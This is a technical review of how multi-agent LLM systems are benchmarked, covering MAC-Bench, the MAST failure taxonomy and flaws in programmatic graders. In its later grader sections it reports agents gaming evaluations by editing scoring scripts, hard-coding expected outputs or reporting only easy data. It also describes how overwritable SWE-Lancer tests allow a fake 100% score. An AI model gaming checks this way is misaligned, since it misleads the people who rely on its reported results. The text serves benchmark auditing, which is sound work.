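Suppose three agents have to choose between two job candidates, A and B. All three know all four of A's strengths. B has six strengths, but each agent knows only two of them, with no overlap. Every agent therefore sees four strengths for A and two for B, and a vote without discussion goes unanimously to A. If the agents pool their facts, B wins by six to four. More votes can't correct the error, because each agent reasonably prefers A given the facts it has.

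The design also allows a simple control in which one agent receives all ten facts. If that agent also chooses wrongly, the problem lies in reasoning about the evidence. If only the team chooses wrongly, it lost information in communication. Hidden-profile tasks can't show that a team is better than a single agent, since the designer created the need for a team by withholding information. They are most relevant where information is divided this way in practice, for example when the agents work for different companies and each holds confidential data.

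Because the designer knows which facts are private, a program can track whether agents share them. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies this to conversations that include tasks from HiddenBench, a hidden-profile benchmark. It distinguishes the count of disclosed facts from a judge model's verdict on whether a conversation contains "information withholding". The two measures can differ because the verdict covers the whole conversation. If agents disclose five of six important facts, the count is still high, but a judge may mark the conversation as a failure.

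### Dependent branches and shared resources

MAC-Bench uses large tasks with branches that affect each other, and the system under test decides how to organize the work. There are no assigned roles or hidden evidence. One task involves moving 48 households into new homes. Each household needs a suitable flat, a settled account, an appointment to collect the keys and a matching set of handover records. Changing a household's flat can affect its fee, where it collects the keys and which officer meets it. An agent can therefore produce an appointment schedule that is correct in itself but no longer fits the allocation of flats.

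Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from the structure of 100 existing tasks, drawn from six collections of office and software work. They split each task into subtasks and recorded every subtask's inputs, outputs and use of shared resources. This produced a graph for each task, in which an arrow connects two subtasks when one needs the other's output, and an undirected link connects them when both change the same resource in ways that affect each other.

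Chen and colleagues extracted small patterns of two or three connected subtasks from these graphs, keeping those that appeared in at least two tasks. They also kept the overall structures into which the patterns fit. A program then chose an overall structure, modified it, and filled it with small patterns. It rejected graphs with circular dependencies or mismatched inputs and outputs. Finally, the researchers turned graphs into concrete tasks, with application records or program code to work on and a programmatic grader.

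The value of this last, creative step is harder to establish. In an exploratory comparison, an automatic review accepted 40% of the task descriptions based on recombined graphs and 47% of those a language model wrote directly. The uncertainty is too large to tell which method is better.

The finished test set has 48 tasks, half in business operations and half in software engineering. Each has between three and ten branches, with a median of five. In 47 tasks, at least one piece of work depends on the results of two or more others, and 38 tasks involve shared resources or records that can change. But in 17 of those 38, the conflict stays within one branch, so a team can avoid it by giving that branch to a single agent.

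The grader reports a progress score, which is the share of a task's goals that the system achieved, and whether the task was resolved. A task counts as resolved only if the system achieved every goal and damaged nothing it was supposed to preserve. In one test on Jinja, a Python library for templates, a solution scored 100% on progress by meeting all five goals, but the grader did not count it as resolved because it altered existing error information.

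Chen and colleagues ran a reference solution for each of the 48 tasks to check that it was solvable, and all passed. On 12 tasks, they also tested the grader with correct alternatives, repaired solutions and deliberately faulty ones. It accepted all 24 correct results and rejected all 36 faulty ones. These checks used revised versions of the tasks, but the systems had run on the originals, so the scores below may still reflect a few early grading faults.

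### What MAC-Bench found

Chen and colleagues compared a single agent in a standard reasoning-and-acting loop (ReAct) with four multi-agent systems. In AOrchestra, a coordinator delegates to one worker at a time. Magentic-One's orchestrator tracks progress and chooses which agent acts next. Meta-Team uses a planner, a developer and a reviewer for software tasks, and a chairman with three workers for business tasks. Superagent's router passes work to other agents through tickets. Each system ran every task once with each of two models.

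| System | Progress with GPT-6 Luna | Tasks resolved | Progress with DeepSeek-Flash | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.7% | 2 of 48 | 21.9% | 3 of 48 |
| AOrchestra | 5.4% | 0 | 6.0% | 0 |
| Magentic-One | 6.5% | 0 | 7.6% | 0 |
| Meta-Team | 22.6% | 3 of 48 | 23.9% | 2 of 48 |
| Superagent | 9.7% | 1 of 48 | 7.7% | 0 |

The best result, 6.25%, is three of 48 tasks. The single agent reached it with DeepSeek-Flash, and Meta-Team reached it with GPT-6 Luna. Meta-Team made slightly more progress than the single agent with both models, but with DeepSeek-Flash its two-point lead has a 95% interval from −6.1 to 10.1 points. It did better than the single agent on 15 tasks and worse on 13. Meta-Team had also adapted its teams on separate development tasks before the test. The other three teams made much less progress than the single agent, which is stronger evidence that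 adding agents doesn't by itself help with interdependent work.

The low scores may be due to token limits and model settings rather than failed coordination. Every run had a limit of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens, depending on the task. With DeepSeek-Flash, between 34 and 44 of each system's 48 runs stopped because they reached it. Both models also ran with their thinking mode switched off. More capable configurations may get considerably further.

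An analysis of nine business tasks, again with DeepSeek-Flash, separates missing work from conflicting work. The researchers checked 14 dependencies, such as whether the dates in a set of bookings matched those in a calendar. For Meta-Team, an average of 36% of the results were consistent and 9% were inconsistent. The remaining 56%, which made up most of the shortfall, could not be compared because at least one of the two outputs did not exist.

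Different agents completed the two sides of a dependency in only six cases, and five of these contained inconsistencies. In a task about market permits, AOrchestra's workers arranged 48 inspections, of which 39 contradicted the allocation of market pitches. In another task, one Meta-Team worker booked training sessions for 20 volunteers and a second kept the calendar, and six volunteers had different dates in the two records. Each date suited the volunteer, so checking either record alone would not have revealed the problem.

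Local tests can miss the same kind of error, as happened when Meta-Team had to restore a tool for building Python packages. The planner took over the command-line interface and left the isolated build environment to the developer, whose test had already shown that an essential part of the environment was missing. The planner then wrote an interface that relied on this part. Its three local tests passed, but 29 of 43 broader tests failed. The team later fixed the handling of command-line arguments but didn't complete the environment, and the final result met three of the five goals.

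### Milestones and who reached them

MAC-Bench gives a team one progress score. Zhu, Du and colleagues also try to capture how much each agent contributed, using a key performance indicator (KPI). During a run, a language model records which of the task's milestones the team has reached and which agents contributed to each. If a task has M milestones and agent j contributed to nⱼ of them, that agent's KPI is nⱼ / M. For a team of N agents, the overall KPI is the average:

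KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

On a task with four milestones, an agent that reaches all of them alone has a KPI of 4/4, or 100%. If three more agents join and contribute nothing, the KPI falls to 4/(4 × 4), or 25%, although the team has achieved the same result. The KPI is also 25% when each of the four agents completes one milestone, which may be an ideal division of labour. A team gets 100% only if every agent contributes to every milestone.

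The KPI equals the share of milestones reached multiplied by the average share of the team that contributed to each. It therefore measures participation as well as progress, and does not distinguish efficient specialization from idleness. This matters most when comparing teams of different sizes. On 20 research tasks, Zhu, Du and colleagues found that the KPI fell as they increased the number of agents from one to seven, and they linked the fall to more complex collaboration. However, a larger team that reaches the same milestones as a single agent gets a lower KPI unless every agent contributes to each of them. The average task score rose gradually in the same experiment. Reporting the share of milestones reached separately from individual agents' contributions would avoid this ambiguity.

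### When good teamwork produces nothing

MultiAgentBench measures coordination by having a judge model score the team's communication (C) and planning (P), each on a five-point scale. The coordination score is the average of the two, (C + P) / 2, and C is 0 if the agents do not communicate. The published tables show this average multiplied by 20, which gives a score out of 100.

In Minecraft, a team running on Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models tested, 75.00 (equivalent to 3.75 out of 5), but the lowest task score, 0.21 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini had by far the best task score, 33.60, with a coordination score of 61.50.

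Zhu, Du and colleagues conclude that coordination can't make up for a model's inability to carry out the task. That is plausible, since a team may agree on a sensible plan and then place the blocks badly. But the judge bases its ratings on the task description, the agents' profiles, and their messages and plans. Clear messages about who will build which wall could earn a high rating even if the plan is unworkable. It's therefore impossible to tell from the score alone whether a team coordinated well but executed poorly, or only sounded coordinated.

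The two scores also diverge outside Minecraft. In coding, the five models' ranking by coordination score is the exact reverse of their ranking by task score. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the highest coordination score and the lowest task score, and GPT-4o-mini the opposite. The same model leads on both measures in only two of the six scenarios, bargaining and Werewolf. Five models are too few to establish that better-rated teamwork harms coding, but the results show that the coordination score can't substitute for a measure of success. The score's reliability is also a concern because the comparison with human raters covered only Werewolf.

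A better measure of coordination would check its effects where possible. In MAC-Bench's volunteer task, a program can compare the bookings with the calendar and count the mismatches, regardless of how polite the two workers' messages were. This requires task designers to specify in advance which outputs must agree, so it's less practical for open-ended work such as a research proposal. For such work, a rating of coordination may be the only option, and it should appear alongside a measure of the result.

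### Counting turns, messages and repeated work

Kim and colleagues take most of their coordination measures from trajectories, also called traces, rather than from a judge's opinion of the agents' teamwork. The table gives the averages of these measures for the five designs described earlier, from a single agent to a hybrid team.

| Measure | Single | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
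|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.466 | 0.370 | 0.477 | 0.463 | 0.452 |
| Reasoning turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

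Overhead is the percentage of extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent. If T is the team's number of turns and T₁ the single agent's, then overhead = (T − T₁) / T₁ × 100%. The centralized team takes 27.7 turns and the single agent 7.2, so the team's overhead is 285%. Kim and colleagues sometimes describe the same figures as multiples of a token budget, but they also report giving all designs the same budget of reasoning tokens. It is safest to read overhead as extra turns because the percentages match the turn counts.

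The number of turns is a poor measure of token use because turns vary so much in length. On MAC-Bench with DeepSeek-Flash, the median AOrchestra run made 995 model calls and the median Superagent run made 132, yet both used about 15 million tokens. Extra turns also don't always add waiting time, since several agents can work at once.

Message density is the number of messages between agents divided by the number of turns. Of the three designs that communicate, the hybrid team has the lowest density because it spreads about the same number of messages over more turns. Multiplying each design's average density by its number of turns gives about 11 messages per task for all three.

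Redundancy is meant to show how much the agents duplicate each other's work, but Kim and colleagues define it in two ways. One is the average similarity of the agents' outputs, calculated by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The other is the share of subtasks that more than one agent performs. These definitions can give different results. If two agents repeat the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions, they have duplicated work, but their outputs may not count as similar. Redundancy is also not always wasteful, because a second calculation can expose an error in the first.

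Efficiency is the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to the single agent, or S / (T / T₁). The decentralized team succeeds on 47.7% of tasks and takes 3.63 times as many turns as the single agent, giving it an efficiency of 0.477 / 3.63, or about 0.13. The single agent's efficiency is 0.466, so the team appears less than a third as efficient despite succeeding slightly more often. This penalty is sensible if each turn uses similar resources, but misleading if the team's turns are shorter or happen in parallel.

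Each of these values is an average for a design, and Kim and colleagues use the same values for every benchmark. They describe how a centralized team generally behaves, but not how much its agents communicated on a particular task. Finding out why a team did badly on one benchmark requires recalculating the measures from that benchmark's traces.

### Two meanings of error amplification

The table reports a 17.2-fold error amplification for independent teams, whose agents work in isolation before an aggregator joins their outputs. This does not mean that these teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues compare failure rates with a second, task-level measure, which divides the team's error rate by the single agent's. The error rate is E = 1 − P, where P is the share of tasks solved.

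The independent team fails about 63 of every 100 tasks and the single agent about 53, a ratio of (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466), or 1.18. Kim and colleagues report about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level measure, but the average success rates in the table give a ratio close to 1.0 for the other three designs. The difference may arise because averaging ratios from separate experiments gives a different result from dividing the overall averages.

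Kim and colleagues define the trace-level measure as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents. They estimate it by analyzing the tokens in each trace, but give no formula for it in the main text. The task-level measure, by contrast, counts a failed task as one failure, however many mistakes the agents made and however much work those mistakes caused. It counts no failure when the agents make several errors and then correct them.

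The task-level ratio also has an upper limit, unlike trace-level amplification. Since the single agent fails 53.4% of tasks, a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1 / 0.534, or 1.87. A weaker single agent would lower this limit, so task-level ratios are hard to compare across benchmarks of different difficulty.

The meaning of the trace-level figure is less clear. Its definition refers to coordination failures, yet trace-level amplification is highest in independent teams, whose agents exchange no messages and among whom Kim and colleagues count no such failures. The coordination failure rates for the other teams are 1.8% in centralized, 3.2% in decentralized and 12.4% in hybrid designs. Elsewhere, Kim and colleagues attribute the figure to agents' errors entering the combined output unchecked, which fits the independent design better than the definition does.

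Trace-level amplification on its own had no statistically significant association with performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other characteristics of the systems and tasks. It may still help identify designs that let mistakes pass unchecked, but it isn't a sound basis for predicting how many tasks a team will fail.

### The MAST taxonomy of failures

A count of turns or errors doesn't reveal what kind of mistake a team made. For that, many researchers use the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed it by analyzing 150 traces with expert annotators. Their full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three categories:

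- **System design:** disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, and not recognizing when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** restarting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting away from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning.
- **Task verification:** stopping too early, checking the result incompletely or not at all, and checking it incorrectly.

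A single run can show several of these failures. In the Python build task, Meta-Team's planner wrote an interface that relied on a missing component. If the developer never reported that it was missing, the failure might be labelled as withheld information. If the developer did report it, the planner ignored another agent's input. The planner's narrow tests could also count as incomplete verification.

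The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Cemri and colleagues also built a language-model annotator because reading long traces by hand is slow. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 between this annotator and the experts.

Experts agree less on some other questions about team failures. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), experts judged stages of coordination in failed runs. Their agreement on the grounding stage, whether the agents had grounded their statements in confirmed facts, was only 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. MAST's 0.88 therefore can't be assumed for other classifications of teamwork. The two values don't show that one taxonomy is better, because the tasks and raters differ.

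Finding the step that caused a failure is harder still. Qi and colleagues describe how one invented fact or misdirected message can spread through several rounds and hide the original error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that human experts disagreed substantially about which steps led to a failure, and that GPT-5.1's answers varied similarly when it was sampled repeatedly. When several steps contributed, a benchmark that accepts only one as the cause may penalize a reasonable diagnosis.

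MAST's categories also make some comparisons between designs unfair. *Ask Your Advisor* points out that several kinds of misalignment can occur only when agents communicate. A single agent can't ignore another agent's input, so a lower rate of misalignment doesn't make it the better system. Comparisons between different kinds of teams have the same problem. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep separate private information. It says that repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations require a shared process, so they do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

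The choice of which runs to label also matters. The analysis in *Ask Your Advisor* covers only failed runs, which is sensible for diagnosis but can mislead when comparing systems. Suppose system A fails 10% of its tasks and half of those failures involve poor verification, while system B fails 40% and a quarter of its failures do. Failures involving poor verification then occur in 5 of every 100 tasks for A and 10 of every 100 for B, even though they make up a larger share of A's failures.

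MAST can still show which part of a team's behaviour has changed. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* compares conversations before and after training. The share with coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and the share with verification failures fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. System-design failures stayed at about 88%. A category that covers so many conversations does little to distinguish one system from another, so the individual failure modes are more informative here.

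A failure taxonomy built from too few traces can leave out rare failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) developed a taxonomy with 26 specific labels from 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs contained all its broader categories but, on average, only 81% of the specific labels. Samples of 200 contained 92%, and even samples of 2,000 sometimes lacked a rare label, such as an agent agreeing just to please another. If failures in other systems are distributed similarly, the 150 traces behind MAST were enough to establish its three categories but may not have included some rare failure modes.

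## Scoring by string matching, state checks and unit tests

A programmatic grader is fixed code that scores a finished run. It may read the agent's final text, inspect the environment after the agent stops, or run code that the agent wrote. In each case it checks something simpler than the task, so it can pass failed runs and fail successful ones.

### Matching text

In whole-string matching, a program extracts the agent's final answer, often removes extra spaces and converts it to lowercase, and checks whether it is identical to a stored answer. Suppose the stored answer to a question about how long a journey takes is "63 minutes". The program rejects "1 hour 3 minutes", although it is correct. It also accepts "63 minutes" from an agent that misread both legs of the journey and reached the right total by luck, because it doesn't check the reasoning.

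Substring matching only requires the stored answer to appear somewhere in the response. *WebChoreArena* follows WebArena in using both exact matching and substring matching, which it calls exact_match and must_include. Substring matching lets an agent answer in a full sentence, but it also accepts "The journey does not take 63 minutes", or a list of every duration from one minute to two hours. It can still reject a correct answer, such as "54 dollars and 4 cents" when the stored text is "54.04".

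WebArena's third text check uses a language model to judge whether the answer means the same as the stored one. This check is not fixed code, but it affects one of the error figures below.

### Comparing the final state

A state check compares the environment after the run with a stored correct result, regardless of what the agent wrote. τ-bench compares the whole database, as in the water-bottle return described earlier. In *WebArena*, a small piece of code called a locator fetches only the relevant value, using a database query, a request to the website or a selector for one page element.

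Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, read the rules and refuse, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes a state check, as does an agent that promises the customer the forbidden change but never makes it. A check limited to selected values can also miss unwanted changes. For example, an agent can correct one product's price, delete another product and still pass.

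State checks can also mark correct work as wrong when a task has more than one correct outcome. If two flights tie as the cheapest and the stored database shows a booking for the first, an agent that books the second fails.

### Running the agent's code

Unit tests call functions in the repaired program and check the results, as in the Django example earlier. The grader then reads the test log to see which tests passed. SWE-bench uses a separate log parser for each repository, and if a parser misses a test or misreads its name, the score can be wrong even when the tests are correct.

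*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong repair that passed its test. Users of seaborn, a Python library for charts, wanted its curve-fitting function to cope with missing data. The project's test used data in which x and y were missing from the same rows. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and stopped with an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the test, but it fails whenever only x values are missing. A test can also reject a working repair if it calls a new helper function by a name that the task never mentions and the repair uses a different name.

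Fuzz testing runs the agent's program and a reference program on the same automatically generated inputs and compares their outputs. KernelBench uses it to grade kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. A kernel can pass without doing the calculation if the correct output is the same for almost any input the generator is likely to produce. One KernelBench task computes relu(x − 2), which subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so a kernel that always returns zeros passes. Another task takes the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into shares that add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/n. A fuzz test can also reject a correct kernel that adds numbers in a different order from the reference, if the slight difference in rounding exceeds the allowed difference.

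### Task validity and outcome validity

The two conditions that Zhu and colleagues set out, task validity and outcome validity, form a chain:

the agent has the ability ⇔ the agent did the task ⇔ the grader reports success

Task validity, the first link, breaks if an agent can succeed through a shortcut without having the ability being tested, or if the task is impossible even for an agent that has it. Outcome validity, the second link, breaks when a grader makes mistakes like those above.

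SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file that the agent could reach. The agent could list and overwrite the file's contents without the password, so it could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

The idle airline agent is harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues present it in their introduction as a failure of task validity, but in their item-by-item assessment they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and record the flaw under outcome validity. Both readings make sense, depending on what the task is. If it is to leave the booking unchanged, the idle agent did it without any knowledge of the rules. If it is to tell the customer why the change is impossible, the agent failed and the grader was wrong to pass it. Requiring a particular fact in the reply would fix the problem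 either way.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. To see which benchmarks developers rely on, they collected those used in eight AI companies' model announcements from January 2024 to March 2025, then added benchmarks that had won academic awards. They narrowed the resulting 78 benchmarks to 17 agentic ones. They combined good practices from these with published reports of flaws, software-testing methods and their own experience of building benchmarks.

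The checklist has three parts:

- Task validity has ten checks. They cover, for example, whether the tools work, whether each run starts from a clean environment, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether a program exists that solves every task.
- Outcome validity has twenty checks, grouped by type of grader. Substring matching, for instance, should handle "not" and resist answers that list every possibility.
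- Reporting has thirteen checks. Developers should publish the data and code, describe known flaws and their effects, give statistical uncertainty, and include baselines such as people and an agent that does nothing.

They then assessed ten of the 17, giving one point for each applicable check that a benchmark satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. A single failed check was enough for a benchmark to be counted, so these figures show how common flaws are but not how serious. SWE-bench Verified is among the seven with outcome flaws only because its developers had not measured the quality of its tests with an objective metric, such as how much of the code they run. SWE-Lancer counts no more heavily, although an agent could score 100% on it without doing the tasks.

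The reporting gaps help explain why some flaws lasted. Only GAIA had reported a result for a trivial system, a search engine, and only MLE-bench had reported statistical significance. Running an agent that does nothing takes minutes and would have exposed the airline problem before release.

Zhu and colleagues set a good example of reporting when they reworked the leaderboard of BIRD, which tests whether a system can turn a question into a database query. In a sample of 500 tasks, 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. They estimate a method's true score as e + (1 − 2e)p₀, where e is this error rate and p₀ is the method's recorded score. The leading method drops from 74.9% to about 69%, and its true rank could be anywhere from 1 to 13.

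The formula assumes that 11.65% of passes and 11.65% of failures are wrong. That is doubtful, because a faulty reference query will usually reject correct answers, and it accepts a wrong one only if the system makes the same mistake. If faulty references only rejected correct answers, the leader's true score would be 74.9 / (1 − 0.1165), or about 85%, rather than the recorded 74.9%. Correcting a score therefore requires knowing both how often the grader rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

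### What the measured errors refer to

Several figures from the checklist paper circulate without their definitions, which matter for how to read them.

| Benchmark | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 38% | Share of airline tasks passed by an agent that returns nothing (6% in retail) |
| WebArena | 5.2% | Upper end of an estimated overstatement of 1.4–5.2% |
| KernelBench | 31 points | Overstated correctness in one published collection of kernels |
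| SWE-bench Verified | 24% | Share of 45 leaderboard entries whose rank changed after corrections |
| OSWorld | 28 points | Understated score of one agent on the 46 browser tasks |

An agent that stayed silent passed 38% of τ-bench airline tasks, more than the 35% that a GPT-4o agent achieved. A capable agent that looks up the booking and properly refuses deserves to pass, so the 38% doesn't mean that every score is 38 points too high. Another trivial agent, which pasted the whole database into its reply, passed 40% of airline and 9.6% of retail tasks. Its extra passes came from tasks that require a piece of database text, which substring matching finds in the paste.

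In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues attribute the 5.2% for WebArena to string matching, but their detailed findings also attribute it to the language model that compares meanings. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but this language model accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes plus 8. It also accepted empty replies to some of the impossible tasks.

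For KernelBench, they sampled three kernels for each first-level task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to find possible flaws and write a test for each. The original fuzz tests had changed only the numbers in the input, never its shape or memory layout. After checking the new tests by hand, they ran them on kernels that Lange and colleagues had published in 2025. The 31 points apply only to those kernels, and another system's kernels could have more or fewer hidden faults.

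Zhu and colleagues write that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are incorrect. The number comes from Yu and colleagues, who compared 45 entries from December 2024 and found that 11 changed rank after correcting the scoring. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on the developers' repair and on every agent patch that had passed, and reviewed by hand the cases where the two behaved differently. This exposed weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks and 92 wrong patches. They also fixed the program that reads the test logs, which had, for example, misread a comment in a Django log as the name of a test. That exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the two changes exposed 169 different wrong patches, nearly half of which were unrelated to weak tests.

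The scores changed little. The leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and the second from 54.2% to 53.6%. A small correction can reorder agents with close scores, so the share of ranks that changed can make the underlying errors seem larger than they are. However, Yu and colleagues re-examined only patches that had passed the tests, so they could not find correct patches that the tests had rejected.

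OSWorld, by contrast, understated performance. Its graders checked for particular elements on live web pages, and by the time of the assessment, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. That is 28% of the section, which matches the reported understatement, so the tested agent apparently lost credit on all 13 tasks.

### Repairs, and tests that ask too much

Zhu and colleagues tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack vulnerable websites. In one type of attack, the attacker makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right. The grader counted the attack as successful whenever the command SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the database never ran it. This had overstated success rates by 33 points before it was fixed. A second fix closed a shortcut to a server that agents were supposed to reach only through the website,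 and success rates fell by another 10%.

Other developers have since corrected τ-bench, OSWorld and WebArena, as described earlier. The graders in WebArena-Verified no longer use a language model. They check the agent's final response and a record of its interactions with the site, according to *Web$hell*.

WebArena-Verified's graders can fail an agent that has completed its task. For some tasks, they recognize success by a particular request that a browser sends when an agent submits a form. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent that calls a website's programming interface instead of clicking through its pages. Baya can create the required forum post without sending that request, so the grader fails it. The researchers therefore kept the corrected task instructions but went back to WebArena's original outcome checks for many tasks. They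 also gave the browser agent they compared with Baya credit when its recorded requests proved success, to avoid penalizing it.

SWE-bench Verified was created to fix problems in the original SWE-bench, and three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 original problems to build it. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues gave it credit for verified tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

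The audit found two main faults. Tests in 35.5% of the audited problems were too narrow because they required details, such as a function name, that the task did not give. Another 18.8% had tests that OpenAI called too wide because they checked for features from other changes to the code. Both faults make tests reject good work, whereas the weak tests that Yu and colleagues found accept bad work. A benchmark can have both problems, and the resulting errors partly cancel out in the average score but not for any particular agent.

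The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every solution that followed only the instructions, no agent could honestly score above 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. The real limit is less definite, because an agent may guess the expected name or remember it from seeing the published repair in training. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed.

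The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar audit of that benchmark, in which a program reads agents' attempts and failure records to flag likely grading flaws. As scores approach 100%, flawed tests may cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

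Graders can also fail because the agent controls them. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents published scientific models, with their code and data, and asked them to improve the models' scores. Agents gamed the evaluation in five of 12 pilot tasks. Some reported results for only the easiest part of the test data, and others changed the scoring script or wrote the expected outputs directly into the program.

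For the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues kept the test data away from the working agent. A second agent ran the submitted model on that data, and a third looked for cheating. The third agent flagged none of the runs, although such auditors had caught every known case from the pilot. The researchers had also cleaned up the tasks and clarified their data splits, so separating the grader may not fully explain the lack of flagged runs. Separation is still a sensible default for any task where the agent can run code.

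### Whether grader flaws favour one design

A flawed grader can still rank two systems correctly if it treats both alike. Let p be a system's true success rate, b the share of its successful runs that the grader fails, and a the share of its failed runs that the grader passes. The recorded score is

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If the error rates a and b are the same for both systems, the recorded gap between them is (1 − a − b) times the true gap. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, a true lead of ten points is recorded as eight, so the better system still leads. But if the error rates differ between systems, two equally good systems can receive different scores. Suppose a team and a single agent both succeed on 60% of tasks, and the grader passes no failed runs. If it rejects 5% of the single agent's successes and 15% of the team's, the single agent scores 57% and the team scores 51%.

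A grader's error rate can differ even between two settings of the same agent. Gan and colleagues tested a GPT-5.5 agent on WebArena-Lite with limits of 15 and 25 actions. WebArena's automatic grader passed 49 runs with the shorter limit and 43 with the longer one, but human review raised the counts to 58 and 57. The grader had missed 16% of the confirmed successes in the first setting and 25% in the second, so most of the apparent harm from allowing more actions came from grading errors. The reviewers checked only runs the grader had failed, and mistaken passes could change the comparison again.

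The most direct evidence about teams comes from Yang and Shi, who compared a single agent with a centralized team on τ²-bench and set a token limit for each team run. When a team reached the limit, the run ended with a fixed message and the grader scored the database as it stood. Depending on the model, 13% to 39% of these cut-off runs still passed in the airline domain, where 24 of the 50 tasks require the agent to change nothing. In the telecom domain, where someone usually has to repair the phone, 0% to 13% passed.

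By a rough count from the published rates, these runs account for about a fifth of the team's airline passes. The single agent had no ceiling in the main comparison, so none of its runs ended this way. Some of these passes may be deserved, because the team could have finished the job before the cutoff. Even so, the flaw probably helped the team more than the single agent. Yang and Shi therefore also planned to measure success separately on tasks that require a change to the database.

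The database check also misses forbidden promises made only in conversation, but this flaw doesn't clearly favor either the single agent or the team. A language model reviewed the airline runs that had passed and flagged forbidden statements or offers in 6.5% of the single agent's runs and 5.1% of the team's. The difference is small, and nobody checked the model's flags against human labels.

None of these studies measured how the wording of final answers affects teams' scores, so the effects described here are inferences. Exact matching could penalize a team for rewording a correct answer, as suggested earlier. Substring matching could favour a team, because an agent that combines the findings of several others may write a longer answer. A longer answer has more chances to contain the stored text, including as an alternative that the team dismissed. The same team could therefore lose points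 on one benchmark and gain them on another with no change in how well it works.

State checks don't depend on wording, but they may favour teams in another way. Several agents acting at once have more opportunities to change something they shouldn't, and a grader that checks only the relevant values would miss those changes. Unit tests could also favour teams, because if one member reruns the visible tests, the team may learn to satisfy them without fully repairing the program. A single agent can do that too, so the size of any difference has to be measured.

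As a precaution, researchers can require every system to end with a short answer in a fixed format and pass each answer through the same formatting step. They can then read a random sample of passes and failures from each system, without knowing which system produced them, and estimate a and b separately. Reviewing only the failures, or only one system, can introduce a new bias.

### The case for fixed code

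Despite these errors, programmatic graders have practical advantages. They are inexpensive to run, and the same code gives the same saved result the same score unless the test has a random element. Researchers can also inspect the graders. Zhu and colleagues could find the idle-agent flaw by reading the rules and running a trivial agent, and anyone can repeat the experiment.

Scoring with fixed code also makes mistakes easier to correct. Yu and colleagues rescored dozens of agents from their saved patches, without rerunning the agents. Writing the extra tests cost an average of $1.60 per task in model fees, and the same tests can be used on future entries. Correcting human ratings in a comparable way would require people to review the work again.

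These advantages depend on someone having foreseen the ways a run can succeed or fail. Ninety-three professional developers helped vet SWE-bench Verified, but it still contained weak tests and tests that rejected good fixes. A consistent grader repeats such a mistake on every run, so more runs make the average more precise without making it more accurate. Some qualities are also hard to encode, so a patch may pass every test even though the project's maintainers would refuse to merge it.

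Programmatic graders are the best first choice when a task has a definite result that a program can check, such as a changed booking or a repaired function. Before trusting a grader, developers should test it with two different correct solutions, an agent that does nothing and an agent that outputs everything it can find. Research summaries and advice can have many good answers, so a list of accepted strings or states is unlikely to be complete.

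## Human raters and how agreement is measured

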